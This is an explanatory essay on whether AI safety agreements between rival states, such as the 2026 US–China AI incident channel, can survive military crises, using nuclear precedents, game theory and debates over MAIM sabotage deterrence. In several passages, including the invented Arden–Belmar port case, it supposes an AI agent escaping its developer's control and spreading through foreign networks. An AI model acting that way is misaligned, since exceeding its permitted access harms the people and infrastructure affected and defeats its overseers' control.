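# Can AI safety agreements between rival states survive military crises?

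## What the agreements promise and what it means to survive a crisis

An AI safety agreement is any agreement between states to reduce dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). It may only set up an alert line between two capitals, or it may cap the training of AI systems and have inspectors check compliance. Such agreements are hardest to keep between rivals, states that prepare to fight each other and occasionally come close to doing so. In such a crisis, a warning from the other side is more valuable than at any other time, but each government also has more reason to doubt it. Whether an agreement made in calmer months still works in a crisis is a long-standing question in nuclear arms control that now also applies to AI.

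The question became practical in September 2026, when US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China announced the agreement through its state news agency (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026), and the White House announced it in a fact sheet that calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). An AI incident is a harmful or unintended act by an AI system that could affect another state, or for which one state might blame another. When the channel was announced, it was unclear which incidents would warrant a call (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Because the channel is too new to have a history, evidence about how it might fare has to come from older agreements,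 most of them nuclear, and from the crises that struck while those agreements were in force.

### Crisis and long hostility

An acute military crisis is a period of days or weeks in which two states are fighting or each thinks fighting may be imminent. Examples include the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. A trade war or a decade of bad relations does not meet this definition.

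Prolonged hostility and acute crises can damage an agreement in different ways. Over years of hostility, a government has time to weigh an agreement and deliberately drop it as a protest or a bargaining move. In an acute crisis, the more likely problem is that nobody with authority answers the phone, or that nobody believes the caller.

New START, the treaty that from 2011 capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down in the slower way. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), both sides paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia then refused to reschedule them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. President Vladimir Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. American and Russian forces were not fighting each other at the time, so the episode is good evidence of what a long confrontation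 can do to a treaty but much weaker evidence of what happens in a week when both sides expect war.

### Five kinds of agreement

In diplomacy, a confidence-building measure is an agreed step, such as giving notice of a missile test, that is meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other but does not limit their forces. Agreements of this kind require quite different things.

A crisis channel, or hotline, is a standing line between governments or armed forces for urgent messages. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in 1963, after a crisis in which letters between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. The AI incident channel of September 2026 would be a similar line. Neither side is obliged to send anything over a channel, but neither can claim that it had no way to do so.

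A notification agreement obliges each side to tell the other about a specified event, before or soon after it happens. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that a test would not look like an attack. For AI, two governments might promise to tell each other within hours if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) has escaped its developer's control and is spreading through foreign networks. The main difficulty in drafting such a promise is specifying the event. A missile launch is easy to define, but a term like "serious incident" leaves each government to decide when the duty applies.

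Some agreements are restraint commitments, in which states promise not to do something. In 1988, for example, India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. A possible AI example dates from November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that Trump and Xi agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Restraint commitments are hard to study because a state that leaves a nuclear plant alone because of its promise behaves just like one that never wanted to attack it.

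Rivals also exchange safety methods, test results and lessons from accidents. Two years after the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to work together on the safety of civilian power reactors. Bessent expected something similar for AI. He said the United States and China would share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides don't need to discuss testing methods during a crisis, but earlier exchanges may leave them with specialists who know one another and can judge whether the other side's account of an accident makes technical sense.

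The most demanding kind is the verified limit, a cap on weapons or activities that each side can check by inspection, data exchange or its own sensors. Unlike confidence-building measures, it restricts what the parties may have or do. The standard nuclear example is the START treaties, the American–Russian series that included New START. Under START I, as Wasil and colleagues describe it, each side could make routine inspections and short-notice visits to suspect sites. Each also kept inspectors around the clock at certain facilities, where they could examine any vehicle large enough to hide a treaty-limited item. Both sides monitored each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with that monitoring. The summit announcements of 2026 contain nothing comparable for AI, but such an agreement might cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a single model and let foreign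 inspectors into data centres to check.

These agreements differ greatly in how much they require the parties to give up. A telephone line gives away almost nothing, while inspections expose military or commercial secrets. Agreements that demand little are easier to keep when relations collapse, but their survival is also less impressive. A government may keep a promise through a war because the promise never stopped it from doing anything it wanted to do.

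### Four tests of survival

People who disagree about whether an agreement "survived" a crisis often mean different things by the word. It has at least four possible meanings: the agreement stayed legally in force; the parties carried out its routine duties on schedule, such as test calls, annual lists and inspections; someone used it during the crisis; or it changed what the parties did.

An invented case shows how much the answer can depend on what counts as survival. Suppose two rival states, Arden and Belmar, sign an agreement on AI incidents. Each promises to alert the other to any incident it judges serious. Duty officers test the line on the first of every month, and each January the governments exchange lists of the officials who may send an alert. Three years later, a collision at sea kills eleven Belmari sailors, and both navies send large forces to sea. Neither government renounces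 the agreement, and the duty officers still test the line on the first of the month.

On the third, an AI agent that an Arden company built to look for software flaws gets loose and stops the cranes in Belmar's largest port. Arden's officials find out within two hours. They argue about whether stopped cranes are "serious", then about whether an alert would amount to a confession, and they send nothing. Belmar's generals mistake the stoppage for the start of an attack and disperse their missiles.

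The agreement stayed in force and the officers carried out every scheduled duty, so it passes the first two tests. It fails the third because nobody sent an alert, and the fourth because Belmar's generals acted as they would have without the agreement. Arden did not break its promise, which was to report only what it judged serious. If Arden's officials had sent the alert within the hour, and Belmar's generals had read it, taken it for a trick and dispersed the missiles anyway, the agreement would have passed the third test, use, but still failed the fourth, effect.

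Real agreements can also fail in a different order. After Russia suspended New START, the treaty remained legally in force, but its inspections had stopped. Both governments still said they would stay within its numerical limits. On its face, the agreement failed the test of being carried out but kept some of its effect. Wasil and colleagues add that without the inspections, neither side could readily confirm that the other was keeping to the limits.

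Diplomats use the word "abeyance" when one side stops carrying out a treaty without formally ending it, as India did in 2025 with the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus rivers between it and Pakistan. A treaty in abeyance counts as having survived if survival is judged only by legal status. The opposite is insulation, in which the parties keep carrying out an agreement while their wider relationship breaks down. Supporters of AI safety agreements between rivals hope for insulation.

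The test of use depends on the kind of agreement. For a hotline, it means a call or a message. For a notification agreement, it means that during the crisis a government gave notice of a real event it could have kept to itself. A restraint commitment is in use when a planner removes a target from a list because of it, though outsiders will seldom learn of this. For a verified limit, the nearest equivalent is an official checking the inspection data before believing an alarming report.

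### The rivalries behind the cases

The United States and the Soviet Union were the main opponents in the Cold War, which ran from the late 1940s to the Soviet collapse in 1991. Together they built more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. They armed opposite sides in wars from Korea to Afghanistan but never openly fought each other. Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and the treaties covering it. Its relations with the United States turned openly hostile again after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

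India and Pakistan have been rivals since the partition of British India created them in 1947. They had fought three wars by 1971, two of them over Kashmir. A ceasefire line called the Line of Control still divides the region. Both countries declared themselves nuclear powers in May 1998, and a year later they fought again after Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control near Kargil. In 2019, after a suicide attack on Indian paramilitary police, Indian aircraft bombed a site at Balakot, inside Pakistan.

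India and Pakistan differ from the Cold War rivals in how they view limited force, which affects any comparison between the two pairs. American and Soviet leaders believed that any use of force between them would escalate rapidly towards nuclear war. Indian and Pakistani leaders have grown more willing to use limited force because each side trusts the other to stop short of the nuclear level, according to *Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* (Cervasio, Wheeler and McClafferty, 2024). Cervasio and colleagues drew this from meetings with policy experts and former officials, and they warn that the confidence could turn into complacency. South Asia therefore provides examples, mostly missing from the Cold War, of agreements between nuclear powers that were actually shooting at each other.

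India and China, also both nuclear-armed, have never settled their Himalayan border. They fought a war over it in 1962 and later agreed on rules to keep their patrols from fighting. In June 2020 a brawl in the Galwan Valley killed twenty Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers.

The United States and China have not fought a war since Korea in the early 1950s. The most likely cause of another is Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms. Relations can change quickly. Trump escalated a trade war with China in 2025 and received Xi warmly in Washington the next year. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed at that summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An AI agreement matters most at present for this pair of rivals, which also has the least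 experience of an acute crisis under such agreements.

### What case evidence can show

Historical cases can disprove absolute claims. If two states keep exchanging lists of nuclear sites in the same year that they bomb each other, then the claim that no agreement between enemies can outlast fighting is false. Cases can also show how an agreement worked or failed, if the record establishes who sent a message, when it arrived and what the recipient did next.

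Past crises are weak evidence of how often agreements survive, because there are few nuclear-armed rivals and they have not had many more acute crises. If each crisis independently had a 39% chance of ending an agreement, the agreement would still survive six in a row about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Six survivals out of six are therefore compatible with quite a fragile agreement. Crises are also not independent, since governments learn from the last one and sometimes learn the wrong thing.

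Secrecy further limits the evidence. Governments rarely publish what passes over a hotline. Even the commission that the United States and the Soviet Union created to settle disputes under START I met in confidence, as Wasil and colleagues note. Much of the remaining evidence comes from participants' memories, and participants do not always agree on how dangerous a crisis was. Strobe Talbott, then US deputy secretary of state, wrote that President Bill Clinton thought the world was closer to nuclear war over Kargil than it had been over Cuba. The Indian and Pakistani experts who met with Cervasio and colleagues found talk of South Asia as a "nuclear flashpoint" too alarmist. Whether Kargil was a severe or a modest test for the agreements that were in force at the time depends on whose account one believes.

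The largest gap concerns the test of effect, because nobody can observe the same crisis without the agreement to see whether it changed what the parties did. A misunderstanding that a timely notice prevented may leave no trace, while an unanswered hotline attracts attention, so the visible record probably leans towards failure. But agreements can also look more effective than they are, because governments tend to sign promises they expect to keep, and to sign them when relations are improving. If fewer dangerous incidents follow, the better relations may be the cause. For example, American and Soviet warships had fewer alarming encounters after the two navies agreed on rules of conduct in 1972, but relations between the two governments were also improving in those years.

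Evidence on the four tests is therefore uneven. An agreement's legal status is public, and whether the parties kept to its schedule usually is too. Evidence of its use emerges only in part, sometimes decades later. Researchers nearly always have to infer its effect, and the strongest evidence is a document or a witness from inside the crisis showing that somebody was about to act, received a message and then did something else.

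## The case that narrow technical agreements can outlast hostility

People who think rivals can keep agreements through a crisis mostly mean narrow ones. They accept that two states on the edge of war may drop much of what they have signed, but they expect an agreement to last if it deals with one technical danger, is easy to keep and protects each side from something it fears. Their main example is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, call it the only instrument between the two countries that both have unfailingly carried out. Akhtar teaches in Lahore and Neog heads a research institute in India, so the judgement comes from both sides of the border.

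### Fear in place of trust

An agreement that depends on trust is likely to fail in a crisis, when trust is lowest. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's essay *What can we learn from South Asia's most under-appreciated nuclear safeguard?*, written shortly after the fighting of May 2025, argues that India and Pakistan don't need trust to keep the non-attack agreement. A strike on a reactor could spread radioactive material over the attacker's own territory, and nobody could undo the damage. The essay contrasts the agreement with the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides a resource and has legal procedures for settling disputes. A government can stop cooperating over rivers and start again later. The essay advises negotiators elsewhere who can't build trust to build "fear of irreversible loss."

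Both countries felt this fear before they signed, since each thought the other could strike something it stood to lose. According to Akhtar and Neog, Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 made Pakistani leaders worry that their own plants might be next. Indian leaders worried about the F-16 fighters that Pakistan had acquired from the United States.

Researchers who want a similar arrangement for AI look for the same symmetry. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, expect American officials to object that China will demand concessions in return for taking part. They answer that neither government has a reason to use the channel as leverage if both see roughly the same danger, and they find some signs that both do. The Trump administration seems to have moved towards closer oversight because of Mythos, a powerful model that its American developer,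 Anthropic, gave only a limited release. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, adds that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder described the results as similar to his company's.

These signs show that people in both countries worry about similar things, but not that an AI accident would hurt both countries as surely as fallout would. A runaway AI agent might shut down only one country's ports, and the other government would then have less reason to help.

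### Little to fight over

The non-attack agreement is two pages long and has three articles. The first bars each state from any action, direct or indirect, "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to," a nuclear installation in the other country. The second requires each state to send the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January and whenever there is a change. The third deals with ratification. Akhtar and Neog consider this narrowness critical to the agreement's success.

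The Indian–Pakistani agreement covers a single subject, but it has no exceptions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, protects nuclear power stations only under certain conditions, so a government that wants to attack one can argue that those conditions no longer apply. The Indian–Pakistani agreement also protects research reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. Some analysts have proposed adding large dams, or exchanges of information about terrorist threats. Akhtar and Neog warn that such additions could make the agreement too cumbersome to use and put its simple core promise at risk.

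Several proposals for AI follow the same reasoning. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai says cooperation should be reciprocal and limited to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems. She adds that China would not accept a passive role in a framework that the United States alone had defined. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts in which neither side makes concessions in return for the other's actions. Neither government could then accuse the other of failing to keep its side of a bargain.

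There may be very few suitable topics. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes a poll in which veterans of official US–China dialogues rated twelve possible topics for AI talks. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue, and one of those was nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement.

Narrow agreements work best for safety information that a state can share without losing an advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. The analogy works for test methods and risk standards. It is weaker for news of an accident during a military crisis, because a state may fear that its rival will use the information to plan an attack, a concern Boeing and Airbus don't have about each other.

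### Habit and insulation

When an exchange has a fixed date, nobody has to decide each year whether to hold it. If India and Pakistan exchanged their lists of nuclear installations only when both thought it useful, a minister would have to approve the exchange each year and defend it when relations were bad. Because the exchange is due every 1 January, officials send the list unless somebody orders them not to, and that order would itself be a public step towards confrontation.

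Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a similar lesson from US–China experience, including the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that the two governments can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit. Elmgren and Koh want officials to use an AI incident channel for routine exchanges, so that it already works when an emergency comes. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise urge the two governments to form a habit of talking before they need it.

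Regular use of a channel could help in two ways, and advocates often conflate them. It makes the channel work better, because the officers know the procedure and recognise each other's names. It might also make governments reluctant to stop using it. The first effect is easy to believe, but it doesn't help if a government has decided not to call.

A stronger hope is that narrow technical agreements can be insulated from wider hostility. NTI cites the non-attack agreement between India and Pakistan, which still holds although the two countries have had no bilateral dialogue since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) similarly describes Brookings' long-running unofficial talks with Tsinghua University on AI and national security as "sustained by mutual interest, not mutual trust", even in tense periods. But unofficial talks don't commit any government to anything, so their survival is weak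 evidence that an official agreement would last.

Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that political disputes disrupted earlier US–China communication lines. To protect the new channel from such disputes, they suggest housing it in civilian agencies and keeping hostile acts by either state off its agenda. An official could then report a malfunction without starting an argument about espionage.

### Why a crisis might break one promise and spare another

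Game theory gives this view a more exact form. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or to cheat without knowing the other's choice. Here, cooperating means keeping an agreement. Four numbers describe what a player gets in one round:

- T, the temptation: it cheats while the other keeps the agreement.
- R, the reward: both keep the agreement.
- P, the punishment: both cheat.
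- S, the "sucker's payoff": it keeps the agreement while the other cheats.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. If the players meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get P, although both would have preferred R.

Repetition changes this, because a player who cheats today can suffer for it tomorrow. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Each state can leave the other's alone because shooting one down would put its own at risk. The threat of retaliation works only if the states care enough about later rounds. A number d, between 0 and 1, expresses how much they care. A payoff one round from now is worth d times as much as the same payoff today, a payoff two rounds away is worth d² times as much, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's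 Dilemma* explains that d can equally stand for the probability that there will be another round.

Suppose each state will keep the agreement until the other cheats and will then cheat for ever. A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every round:

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later round:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d(T − P), and rearranging gives the condition:

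**d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

The top of the fraction is what a state gains by cheating now. The bottom is how much better successful cheating is for the state than the mutual cheating that follows. The larger the immediate gain, the more the state must value the future to resist cheating.

A crisis can affect both sides of the condition. It lowers d, because a leader who expects war within days has less reason to care about next year's exchange and may doubt it will happen. It can also raise T, because secrecy and surprise are worth more when fighting may be near.

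In this example, two agreements each give a state a payoff of R = 3 when both sides comply and P = 1 when both cheat. They differ in T, the payoff from cheating while the other side complies. Cheating on a notification agreement gains little, so T is 3.5. Secretly breaking a verified limit on a weapon or on AI training might give a state a decisive lead, so T is 9. Each agreement can hold only if d, the weight a state gives to future payoffs, is at least (T − R)/(T − P). That threshold is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 for the notification agreement and 6/8 = 0.75 for the verified limit. If a crisis cuts d from 0.9 to 0.5, d is still high enough for the notification agreement but too low for the verified limit.

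| | Notification agreement (T = 3.5) | Verified limit (T = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest d at which it holds | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Normal times, d = 0.9 | Keeping: 30; cheating: 12.5 | Keeping: 30; cheating: 18 |
| Crisis, d = 0.5 | Keeping: 6; cheating: 4.5 | Keeping: 6; cheating: 10 |

Both agreements hold in normal times. In the crisis, the notification agreement still holds but the verified limit fails, even though the two governments and their hostility are the same for both agreements. These numbers only illustrate the argument, and nobody has a way to measure d for a real government.

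In the model, NTI's argument about fear implies that T may be lower than R if bombing a reactor would contaminate the attacker's own land. The threshold then falls below zero, and the promise holds even for a government that cares nothing about the future. This is the most robust kind of agreement possible, but neither side wanted to break it in the first place. The written promise may still help military planners by specifying exactly which sites to avoid.

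For notification agreements, T may rise above 3.5, and with d at 0.5 the example agreement survives only while T is no more than 5. Reporting a routine software fault does a government little harm. In a standoff, however, an alert about an escaped AI agent could look like a confession, as Arden's officials feared in the invented port case, or reveal what the agent was built to do. Honest reporting may therefore become much more damaging to a government in exactly the event for which the two sides wrote the agreement.

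The derivation also assumes that each side can see whether the other has cheated. India and Pakistan each know on 1 January whether the other's list has arrived, but they cannot easily tell whether a site is missing from it, and Akhtar and Neog concede that the agreement has no means of verification. Similarly, if a government never reported an AI accident, the other side might not find out and so would not know to retaliate.

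Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if each state expects the other to cheat, neither has a reason to cooperate. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experiments in which 2,415 people played the game for money. By their seventh repeated game, only about 49% cooperated in the opening round even when d was high enough to support cooperation, compared with 14% when it was too low.

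Part of the reason was S, the payoff from being the only one to cooperate. S does not appear in the condition, but players who were unsure of their partner also had to consider it. Suppose a state in the example crisis thinks its rival is equally likely to cheat from the start or to cooperate until betrayed. It should then keep the notification agreement only if S is at least −0.5. This supports the preference for exchanges that reveal little, since a state that sends such a notice and gets nothing back has not lost much.

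The experiments give less support to the idea that habit can replace incentives. Where d was too low to support cooperation, 34% of players cooperated at the start of their first game, and that share fell to 14% by the seventh as they gained experience. Laboratory players lack the duty officers and treaties that governments have, but they learned to stop cooperating when it was not in their interest.

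### What the cases should show

If this view is right, two rivals in a crisis are likely to keep exchanging notices and lists, which take little effort, after they have stopped observing more burdensome limits. They are also likely to keep promises that protect both sides from a shared disaster more reliably than bargains over a resource. Comparing agreements within one rivalry is a fairer test than comparing a South Asian promise with a Soviet one, because the level of hostility is the same for both agreements.

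Governments are more likely to keep performing duties that the other side can see, such as submitting a list on a fixed date, than duties they can neglect in secret. Channels that officials use every month should carry more messages in a crisis than similar channels left idle. Governments looking for a way to punish a rival will probably leave narrow safety agreements alone in most cases.

It would count against this view if a government suspended an easily maintained exchange as a protest, a verified limit outlasted a hotline between the same rivals, or nobody answered a well-practised hotline. One such case would not refute a claim about what usually happens, but several would suggest that leaders care more about the signal they send by stopping an agreement than about how easy it is to keep.

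If an agreement stayed in force and its scheduled activities continued, that would support only the weaker half of the view, especially if the agreement demanded as little as the AI dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these would neither restrain either country's AI development nor change the balance of power between them. It would be much stronger evidence if one country, during a crisis, alerted the other to something it had good reason to hide.

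## The case that interests decide and agreements follow

Sceptics accept most of the facts that supporters of narrow agreements cite, including that India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear sites every January, but they dispute why such agreements last. In their view, governments decide what they want, sign agreements that suit them, and keep those agreements for as long as they suit. If an agreement lasts through a crisis, the most likely reason is that neither government had much to gain by breaking it.

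### Promises that states would have kept anyway

The general version of this argument comes from a 1990s dispute among treaty scholars. One group had found that states mostly comply with treaties even though hardly anybody punishes violations. They concluded that enforcement matters little and that breaches usually result from vague wording or weak administration. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign.

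In one analogy, a school board member who supports cuts to music budgets attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the budget was cut, and fifteen in a district that kept its budget. She counts equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise seldom spend years negotiating a promise they expect someone to break repeatedly.

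Suppose two rivals sign forty promises that require no sacrifice and two that require a substantial one. If they keep all forty easy promises and one of the hard ones, their compliance rate is 41 out of 42, or 98%, even though they broke one of the two hard promises.

Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure the early American–Soviet arms treaties were shallow. The 1972 SALT interim agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%.

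Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In the paper's model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. For the same reason, the verified limit in the earlier repeated-game example failed before the notification agreement did. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, was unusually ambitious and was often violated. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons each when the limit was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically.

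Supporters of narrow agreements have a good reply on hotlines. Downs and colleagues argue about treaties that make states cut back something collectively harmful, such as tariffs or arms. A hotline is more like a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Once both sides have a procedure, neither gains much by departing from it, so they can comply without enforcement and still benefit. Downs and colleagues also accept that a shallow treaty may bring large benefits. For example, an accident notice that takes ten minutes to send might persuade a general to leave his missiles where they are.

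Governments choose their promises in calmer months, and a promise that was easy to keep then may become hard to keep in a crisis. If a government keeps it anyway, the ease of the original promise no longer explains its behaviour. Crises therefore test this argument better than years of routine compliance, provided that the promise did become hard to keep.

### An agreement with little in it

The emptiness argument uses similar reasoning about the supporters' main example, the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility "Non-Attack" Agreement*, acknowledges that the two countries had by then exchanged lists of these facilities 26 times without interruption, including during military crises. He still calls the agreement "merely symbolic" and thinks any stabilising influence it once had is long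 gone.

Dalton's main evidence is what the two governments probably leave out of their lists. Indian and Pakistani analysts consistently argue that the lists are partial, and some suggest that each side has omitted a uranium enrichment plant. He thinks neither side declares where it stores nuclear weapons, although a broad reading of the agreement would cover those sites. Each side's military planners have strong reasons to hide their own storage sites and target the other side's. Dalton expects each side to attack such sites in an escalating war, whether or not the agreement protected them. On this account, the promise holds where neither side much wants to break it and would fail where an attack might bring a military advantage.

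The lists are secret, so nobody outside the two governments can confirm what is missing. Even if Dalton is right, the promise is useful if it keeps the declared power reactors off target lists. Dalton wants to expand the agreement by adding perhaps 50 or 75 large dams from each country and warnings of terrorist threats. He assumes that a modest exchange can be the basis for something more demanding. The two governments had not tried this after 26 exchanges, which supports his criticism of the agreement more than his proposal to expand it.

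### Agreements as targets

An agreement that both sides value has a different weakness. During a crisis, a government often wants to punish its rival without using force, and it can do so by suspending talks or ceasing to carry out an agreement. This is public, does the government itself little harm, and is easy to reverse. It can even give the government something to bargain with. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) describes how Beijing has withheld defence contacts to show displeasure and later offered to resume them as a "concession".

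The temptation to suspend an agreement depends on how much each side values it. If a monthly exchange is worth one unit to the government that suspends it and five to its rival, the rival loses five units and the suspending government loses one. A government that publicly calls an AI safety channel indispensable may therefore be showing its rival where to apply pressure. Linking issues creates the same problem. Downs and colleagues mention linkage as a way to enforce treaties, as between the United States and the Soviet Union when Henry Kissinger ran American foreign policy. But when the threat of losing trade is used to enforce an arms agreement, a state can also stop carrying out that agreement because of a trade dispute.

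Sceptics can dismiss an agreement that demands little of either side as worthless, and they expect a valuable one to be used as leverage. The best reply is that an agreement can be about equally valuable to both sides, so a government that suspends it hurts itself as much as its rival. Supporters therefore prefer promises against shared disasters to bargains like the Indus Waters Treaty, where one country controls something that the other needs.

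Retaliation gives governments another reason for caution. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of the scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise, warned that a state may later need help from the government it is thinking of punishing, and that one reprisal can set off a long series. Their warning is persuasive for agreements that take months to restart, such as inspections. It is weaker for a telephone line, because a government may think it can stop answering for a few days and then resume, even though those days could matter more in an acute crisis than the preceding years.

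### Escalation on purpose

Crisis channels help when neither side wants the crisis, such as when a pilot misjudges a turn or a software agent spreads beyond its intended network, and someone needs to explain quickly. If a government has chosen to escalate, there is no misunderstanding to clear up. Kardon, who wrote the military part of Huang and colleagues' commentary, grants that phone calls may reduce unintentional escalation between the United States and China but says they cannot reduce intentional escalation. The United States says it will fly and sail wherever international law allows, while China claims jurisdiction over nearly all the sea and air space along its periphery. Each side already knows the other's position, so better communication will not reconcile them.

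This argument does not cover accidents, which are what an AI incident channel is mainly for. Accidents can also happen during deliberate confrontations. A government may send ships to a disputed strait on purpose without wanting a software fault to start a war there. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect AI to increase the danger of miscalculation, because leaders would have to make hurried decisions from huge amounts of AI-generated data. If they are right, unintended escalation may become a larger part of the problem.

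The sceptic still has a point that the message might not be believed, since a government that launched a cyberattack on purpose could call it an accident. If a government whose agent had really malfunctioned would send the same message, the recipient can't tell from it which kind of government it is dealing with. The message helps only if it includes something an attacker would be unlikely to give away, such as a working method for stopping the runaway agent.

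### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some sceptics of agreements would rely on threats rather than promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this idea to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that alone possessed such a system might be able to dominate all the others, and its rivals could not trust a promise that it would hold back. They would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected sabotage would have less reason to race.

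MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts first to stop an AI project it finds intolerable. It might begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think such attacks are feasible because advanced training needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and because security at most AI developers is lax.

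Critics doubt that governments could see enough of a rival's AI work to know when to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its central objection. According to Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, developers' security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt the work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies extreme risks from AI, finds the reasoning circular, because Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but a government needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on AI developers, and that most projections give a rival months or years between fully automated AI research and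 superintelligence. Their reply is stronger on whether rivals would have time to act than on the circularity.

The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja say that fully autonomous AI research, for example, should trigger sabotage. MIRI objects that AI is taking over research gradually, so a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals have not tested where that limit lies. Governments could also clarify their limits through talks or by carrying out minor sabotage as a warning.

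Some people worry that this last suggestion could lead to escalation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Barnett and Scher think the danger of war is high when states threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, and that a known sequence of steps gives both sides chances to stop. Their defence works only if the other side recognises that a small attack is small.

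Even a believable threat might not deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose rival destroys it. Suppose success is worth V, the project has a probability p of surviving sabotage, and giving up and being sabotaged are both worth zero. Racing is then worth pV, which is positive whenever p is above zero. To deter the racer, the saboteur must add a punishment c, imposed when sabotage succeeds, that satisfies

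**(1 − p)c > pV**

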